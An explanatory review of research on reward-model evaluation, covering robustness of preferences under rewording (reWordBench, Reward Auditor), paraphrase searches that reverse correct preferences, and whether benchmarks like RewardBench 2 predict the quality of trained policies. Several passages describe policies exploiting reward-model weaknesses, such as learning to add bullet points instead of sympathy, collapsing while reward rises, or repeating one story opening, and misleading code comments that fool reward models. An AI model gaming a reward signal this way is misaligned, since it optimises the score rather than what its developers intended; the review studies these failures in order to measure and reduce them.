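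Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning. The accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from over 95% to 73%. It scored the correct answers lower and the wrong answers higher, as it would if it were rewarding the box. A model that relied only on the format would have fallen from 100% to 0%, so this one was also using other information. Its accuracy without any format clue is probably between 73% and 95%. InternLM2-20B's accuracy went from 94% to 95%, so it doesn't seem to have used the clue.

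Swapping the formats leaves other differences in place. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning models, notes that the human-written solutions are usually shorter and less detailed than the generated ones, which may partly explain why accuracy on these items exceeds 95%. It contrasts these items with RewardMATH, a test in which GPT-4 rewrites the correct solution and the reward model must pick it out from nine wrong ones. Most reward models succeed at most about 30% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since guessing gives only 10% on RewardMATH. But a model that beat each wrong answer 95% of the time, independently, would pick the right one in 63% of cases, which is still well above 30%.

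*RewardBench 2* (2025) removes the difference in source between correct and incorrect solutions to its mathematics problems by using language models to write both. Its developers checked every item by hand.

### Do the transformations keep the better answer better?

A change of preference is only a mistake if the better answer is still better after the transformation. Wu and colleagues argue that if a transformation lowers the quality of both answers equally, their order shouldn't change. For back-translation, speech transcription and word deletion, they also required a minimum similarity to the original text. They checked some paraphrases by hand, but acknowledge that they can't strictly guarantee the meaning stayed the same.

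When "# bad" follows every line of code in both answers, average accuracy falls by less than 2 points, so treating both answers equally works as intended. Accuracy falls by 59 points only when the comments misstate which answer is correct. The correct program still runs correctly, and a reward model for code should detect that. But a false "# bad" comment makes correct code a slightly worse answer, so this is closer to a test of resistance to deception than a test of rewording.

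The ciphers are even less like rewording, because a model that can't decode the prompt has to score the responses without the question. The printed example for the cipher with a two-letter shift also wrongly describes a 13-letter shift. This cipher produced the largest average drop of any controlled transformation, 26 points, but I would disregard that result.

Paraphrases are the most realistic case, but their results are the hardest to interpret. Like machine translation, paraphrasing can make the original label wrong. The paraphrasing model also rewrites both answers in its own style, which removes some of the style clues in RewardBench's pairs. If that explains the drop in accuracy, the lower score would be the better measure. This would support the team's claim that RewardBench overstates what reward models can do, but it wouldn't show that their preferences are unstable.

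### A penalty for inconsistent scores

Wu and colleagues also tried to train a steadier reward model. Their model learns from human ratings of single answers instead of comparisons, and they added a second term to its loss:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here s is the human rating of answer y, ỹ is an automatic paraphrase of y, and α, which was 10 in the main experiments, sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the rating is 4, and the model scores the answer 3.8 and its paraphrase 3.2. The first term is 0.2² = 0.04, but the penalty is 10 × 0.6² = 3.6, so training mostly pulls the two scores together.

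| RewardBench section | Standard: original → transformed | With penalty: original → transformed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

On Chat Hard, the penalty roughly halves the drop in accuracy between the original and transformed items, a result the paper's abstract highlights. But about half of that improvement comes from a 4.2-point loss on the original items, and the rest comes from a 3.6-point gain on the transformed ones. On Safety, accuracy falls on both versions, and the drop shrinks only because accuracy falls further on the original items. The team suggests this may be because the training data contained no dedicated safety examples.

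Wu and colleagues consider accuracy on the transformed items a better measure of quality, because a model could do well on the original items by memorizing them. Memorization seems unlikely here, because they trained these models on HelpSteer2, a separate set of conversations. The drop in accuracy on the original items could therefore be a real decline in quality.

On Chat Hard, the penalty unexpectedly helped more with other transformations than with paraphrases, which the model had trained on. The drop from paraphrases barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the drop from all other transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9. The paraphrase drop possibly remained because paraphrasing erases some of the subtle differences between Chat Hard answers, and training for consistency can't restore them.

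To see whether the steadier model was more useful, the team used it to pick the best of 64 answers and fine-tuned a policy on answers picked this way. The resulting answers won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with the standard reward model. The judge was a language model, Llama-3-70B, which had also written the training paraphrases. Length doesn't seem to explain the advantage. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the win rates were 58% and 57% for best-of-64 and 52% for the fine-tuned policy. Each test had only 100 to 250 pairs, so the 52% can't be distinguished from a tie.

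### Training on changes in content

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also worry that paraphrasing can change content by accident. Their method, CROME, uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and deliberately rewrite an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model then learns to prefer the better version. To teach it what to ignore, the team also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Since neither answer is relevant to the new question, differences between them, such as length, shouldn't affect the score.

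Wu and colleagues had not yet released reWordBench, so the CROME team rebuilt 23 of its transformations. CROME beat the other training methods on 21 of them, with an overall gain of up to 9.1%. It was more accurate than RRM, an earlier method for making reward models robust, on both RewardBench and the transformed items. But its accuracy fell almost as much between the two, by 19.8% compared with 21.5% for RRM.

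### Loss of confidence before the preference flips

A reward model can become much less confident in the right answer while still preferring it, and accuracy doesn't measure that loss. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how confident 26 reward models were in the correct answer before and after ten kinds of change to RM-Bench items. They calculated an effect size by dividing the average loss of confidence by the standard deviation of the individual changes in confidence, and used a permutation test to check whether the loss could be due to chance.

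On the chat items, 22 of the 26 models showed a significant loss under at least one change, although the figure in the paper's text is 21. Changes to the answers did more harm than changes to the prompts, as in the 2023 translation experiment. Translating the answers significantly reduced the confidence of 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms did so for 20. Results were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

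Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the better models on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, loses no confidence in its preferences when the answers are made longer or given Markdown, but it does when they are reworded with synonyms (effect size 0.35) or translated (0.44). Reducing a model's style bias evidently doesn't stop wording from affecting its preferences. Showing no loss also doesn't prove that a model is good, because a model that barely distinguishes between the answers has little confidence to lose.

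Zang and colleagues then picked five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones. They used each to train one policy on ordinary data and another on data containing the same kinds of changes, and had GPT-5 compare the two. The higher the risk score, the worse the second policy did against the first, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This shows how much training on the changed data hurts with each reward model, but not which of the ten produces the best policy, because GPT-5 only compared policies trained with the same reward model.

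### Searching for the wording that fails

Average results are a poor guide to the worst case, which matters because policy training searches for high scores. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, searched for paraphrases that reverse a correct preference. For two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, it found them for 38% and 41% of the correctly ranked pairs in a harmlessness dataset, and for 63% and 64% of those in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Both models had ranked only 28% of the TruthfulQA pairs correctly, so the higher figures come from a small set of pairs whose rankings were probably fragile.

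Some of these paraphrases also change more than the wording. In one example, a sympathetic reply to someone who drinks to relax becomes "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding", which a person might well like less.

The team trained a detector on features from a sparse autoencoder. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the detector distinguished the harmful paraphrases from ordinary text with 95% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 73% when a different language model had written the paraphrases, probably because the detector had learned something about the first model's style. Repairing the preferences was harder. On the harmlessness data, the two correction methods restored 20% and 30% of this model's reversed preferences, and both made some correct preferences wrong.

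### Robot reward models

The most careful check of paraphrases comes from robotics, where a vision-language model scores a robot's attempt from 1 to 5 for progress towards a written goal. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, collected 2,390 attempts and 21,673 paraphrases of their goals. They screened every paraphrase with three language models and discarded it if any model detected a change in meaning. In a sample of 210, this filter caught 24 of the 25 paraphrases that human annotators had flagged.

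The scores still contradicted each other when the paraphrases switched between describing an action and describing its result. GPT-5.1 gave the same attempt both a failing score (1 or 2) and a successful one (4 or 5) in 30% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 61%, and RoboReward-4B, a small model trained specifically to score robots, in 9%. Larger general models were not always more consistent.

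Jeung and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a penalty, similar to reWordBench's, on the variance of its scores across paraphrases. Contradictions fell from 20% to 6%, and the average error fell from 1.02 to 0.37 points. The model became more consistent without losing accuracy, but the baseline seems to be the model before any reward training. RoboReward-4B's results suggest that ordinary training on robot scores would have produced much of the improvement.

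## Does a high benchmark score predict a well-trained policy?

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score, but their goal is a better policy. reWordBench cast some doubt on benchmark rankings, because rewording the test items changed the order of the reward models. A more direct check, which takes more compute, is to train a policy with each of several reward models, keeping everything else the same, and compare the policies' performance with the benchmark scores.

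### Early evidence

RM-Bench compares four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series with the policies trained against them using PPO. The policies' results on mathematics, code and safety tasks had a linear correlation of 0.55 with the reward models' accuracy on RM-Bench and 0.21 with their accuracy on RewardBench. If there were no relationship, correlations at least this strong would occur by chance 7% and 51% of the time respectively, so neither is significant at the usual 5% level.

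Even the 7% is generous, because it matches a calculation with twelve data points (four models in three domains) that treats the three results for each model as independent. The team also used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, reasoning that code answers tend to share one style. The choice is defensible, but such choices make it easier to find a correlation.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a policy with each of nine reward models and had people judge the policies. They first generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model's highest-ranked answer to a prompt became the chosen answer, and the team drew the rejected one at random from the ranked list. They then trained a copy of Llama on each set of pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people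 vote between two anonymous answers, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers.

The nine policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, which means the highest-rated policy would win about 56% of votes against the lowest. The original Llama was rated 1178. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly lower than that, though within the margin of error, so training had not improved them in a way voters noticed. One of those four was trained with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best average score on RM-Bench.

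RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. This could be chance, since there were only nine reward models, all selected partly for high RewardBench scores, but the result gives no reason to pick the top-ranked one.

Frick and colleagues also built their own benchmark from 16,038 Arena votes and a set of answers that could be checked for correctness. Its best measures correlated at 0.77 with the policies' ratings. That figure is probably optimistic, since the team compared many measures on only nine policies. The test also resembled the eventual use unusually closely, because the benchmark's votes, most of the training prompts and the final ratings all came from Chatbot Arena.

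A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the policy's rating better than its average score did. One explanation is that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training.

### How RewardBench 2 works

Most earlier benchmarks took their prompts from public tests of language models. If developers judge the policy on the same tests, the benchmark may predict the result only because the prompts overlap. *RewardBench 2*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, mostly avoids this problem. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, and the team checked for overlap with twenty common evaluations.

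| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must do | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Find the answer without factual errors | 84.6% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Find the answer that obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Find the correct solution | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | Prefer an appropriate refusal to three answers that comply | 96.7% |
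| Focus | 495 | Prefer an answer to the prompt over answers to slightly different prompts | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Treat equally valid answers alike | 81.2% |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 84.1%. LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B, a generative judge, follows with 82.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5%.

Outside its Ties subset, RewardBench 2 gives each prompt one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. This format lowers scores even if the individual comparisons are no harder than those in RewardBench. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, for example, scores 95.1% on RewardBench and 76.5% on RewardBench 2. A model that scores the right answer above each wrong one 95.1% of the time, independently, ranks it first of four 86% of the time. The format can explain about half of the drop, and less if the errors cluster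 on the same prompts.

Ties covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. One part of its score tests whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and the other tests whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "indigo" 2.2, while the wrong answer "pink" scores 1.9. The reward model passes the first part but fails the second, because indigo beats pink by only 0.3 while the right answers differ by up to 0.8. Training on these scores would reward the policy more for switching from indigo to red than from pink to indigo.

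### Selecting answers and training with PPO

*RewardBench 2* tested how well its scores predict a reward model's performance in two uses. In the first, a version of Tulu 3 8B from before preference training wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven public evaluations. Each of 113 reward models selected the answers it scored highest, and these were graded. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the grades. Of the benchmark's domains, factuality was the best single predictor, and mathematics was especially informative about grades on mathematics and code.

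A few very bad reward models make such a correlation look stronger. The paper reports both scores for 17 of the reward models, and the correlation between the scores is 0.92. It falls to 0.66 without the three weakest models, which the team deliberately trained on reversed labels. The team also chose a weak policy, because stronger ones gave too many correct answers for the choice of reward model to matter much.

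The second experiment used those 17 reward models to train the same Tulu policy with PPO. The table shows some of the results. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tasks, so their scores can't be compared. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1.

| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
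| Tulu | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu | Tulu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The benchmark identified the very bad reward models. But among reward models that shared the policy's base model and were trained on its prompts, a higher score did not lead to a better policy. Nine such models scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, and the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from a reward model near the bottom of the benchmark range. A policy trained directly with DPO on the same kind of data scored 60.3.

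Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score raised the policy's result by only 0.4 points. It was built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, not on Tulu. All three Llama-based reward models did badly, including one trained only on the Tulu data, so the different base was enough to cause the problem. Two reward models with the right base but only Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, also fell short. If the three reward models with reversed labels are excluded, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72, because the mismatched reward models happened to score high on the benchmark.

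### Why a fixed test set can't show the mismatch

RewardBench 2 tests every reward model on the same answers, which 20 language models and some human writers produced in advance. In PPO, the answers depend on the policy's starting point, the training prompts and the reward model itself. The distribution shift between the benchmark and training therefore depends on the training run. Two developers who use the same reward model to train different policies expose it to different text, but its benchmark score is the same for both.

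In the best-of-16 test, the three Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among answers from the same Tulu policy. They could evidently judge Tulu's ordinary answers, so the problem probably began when training changed the answers. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data had already done worse at choosing among Tulu's answers than others with similar benchmark scores.

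*RewardBench 2* doesn't establish why a different base does so much damage. Reward models rank text from their own base's family slightly higher than other reward models do, so a Llama-based reward model might push a Tulu policy towards Llama's style, but this is a guess. The gap remained when the team weakened the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. However, the evidence covers only one policy and three Llama-based reward models.

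Switching to another benchmark wouldn't help. Across the 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2, RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of the benchmark by Frick and colleagues correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.98. The team advises applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

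Two reward models with the same score can also produce very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, on three benchmarks. It split the RewardBench 2 items into pairs and dropped the Ties subset. Guessing gives 50% on that version, and recent general models such as GPT-5 score around 93%, so its scores aren't comparable with the 84.1% above.

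| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 (pairs) | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy on Arena votes | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Right verdicts with wrong reasons, RewardBench 2 | 36.7% | 20.1% |

The team then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy's average on eight evaluations rose from 53.9 to 59.1, but with RRM-32B the policy's performance collapsed.

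Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the judges' written reasons. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each comparison, then checked whether the judge had identified the same decisive difference. In an illustrative case, a judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

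The share of comparisons that a judge got right for the right reasons correlated at 0.92 with the policies' results on the RewardBench 2 items, compared with 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. But these correlations are based on about seven judges, and the collapsed run strongly affects them. For the other six, the published results give 0.81 and 0.66, a much smaller difference. Gemini 3 Pro supplied the reference reasons and also decided whether a judge's reasons matched them, although the team validated its checks against human annotators.

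Training judges on their reasons as well as their verdicts is a better test of the idea. A 14-billion-parameter judge rewarded only when both were right produced a policy that averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 for a judge rewarded for the verdict alone. Verdict-only training raised the second judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised its share of right verdicts with wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%.

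### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some errors hardly affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied how reward errors affect policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. These methods make an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's current average and less likely if it scores below. Suppose the average is 5, and a reward model scores a good answer at 2 and a bad one at 3. The ranking is wrong, but training will usually push the policy away from both answers. Wrong scores for answers the policy almost never writes also matter little.

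An error in the reward can even help training. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy began with a 50% chance of giving the mediocre answer and at most a 15% chance of giving the best. With correct rewards, it got stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. When the mediocre answer wrongly received −1, the policy moved straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long, but their proof covers only a simplified policy with a single prompt.

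They then trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, on about 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a substitute for human judgement, both to measure how much each policy improved and to relabel the comparisons used to test accuracy. An adjusted accuracy, which ignores errors where the wrong answers still score below the policy's average, usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy. But no version of accuracy had a correlation with improvement as high as 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

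Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted policy performance less well than accuracy on the training prompts. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama policy, the published results give rank correlations of about −0.24 for RewardBench 2, 0.14 for the training prompts and 0.29 for the adjusted accuracy on those prompts. With only 13 reward models, none of these correlations can be reliably distinguished from zero. The relabelling also means that the test measured agreement with ArmoRM rather than with the benchmark's own correct answers.

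InternLM2-1.8B, a small reward model, agreed with ArmoRM on 82.8% of the comparisons from the training set. Of the 13 reward models, it improved the OLMo policy the most, but it made the 1-billion-parameter Llama policy and the Qwen policy much worse, while every other reward model improved both. No single score for InternLM2-1.8B could have predicted all three outcomes.

### More accurate judges, weaker policies

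*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) measured what happens as judges grow larger and more accurate. The task was creative writing, which has no answer key. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on pairs of Reddit stories, using votes as labels. Its choices matched the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. The reference judge then labelled the data for smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some of which gave only a verdict while others reasoned first.

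The reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. The team then used both kinds to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare. The reference judge rated the results. The verdict-only judge produced the best policy in seven of eight settings. Across all eight, policies trained with verdict-only judges had peak ratings that were higher by an average of 126 points, although only five of the gaps were clearly larger than the sampling noise. After their peak, ratings fell by 130 points with the reasoning judges and by 60 with the verdict-only judges.

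More training could also make a judge more accurate but worse at training a policy. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. Larger size helped more reliably. The best verdict-only judge for a policy of 4 billion parameters was the largest, with 14 billion.

The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself is harmful. The reference judge may also favour the verdict-only judges, because it was a verdict-only model from the same Qwen3 family. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger Qwen model compare the policies' stories, it chose those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is indistinguishable from a tie. High ratings also didn't reflect a loss of variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the top-rated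 verdict-only policy began with the same line.

### Choosing harder or more varied comparisons

Two other tests change which comparisons the reward models are scored on. PMDC selects the items on which reward models disagree most. If two models prefer different answers and one answer is better, only one model is right, so the item helps show which model is better. Items that both models get right can't show this, so the selection matters most for strong reward models, which agree on most ordinary items.

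RMGAP tests reward models on users with different preferences. Most benchmarks treat one answer as better for everyone, so a reward model can do well on them by learning one general set of preferences. That strategy fails when one user wants a short answer and another wants a detailed one. The best of the 24 reward models tested on RMGAP scored only 49.27%.
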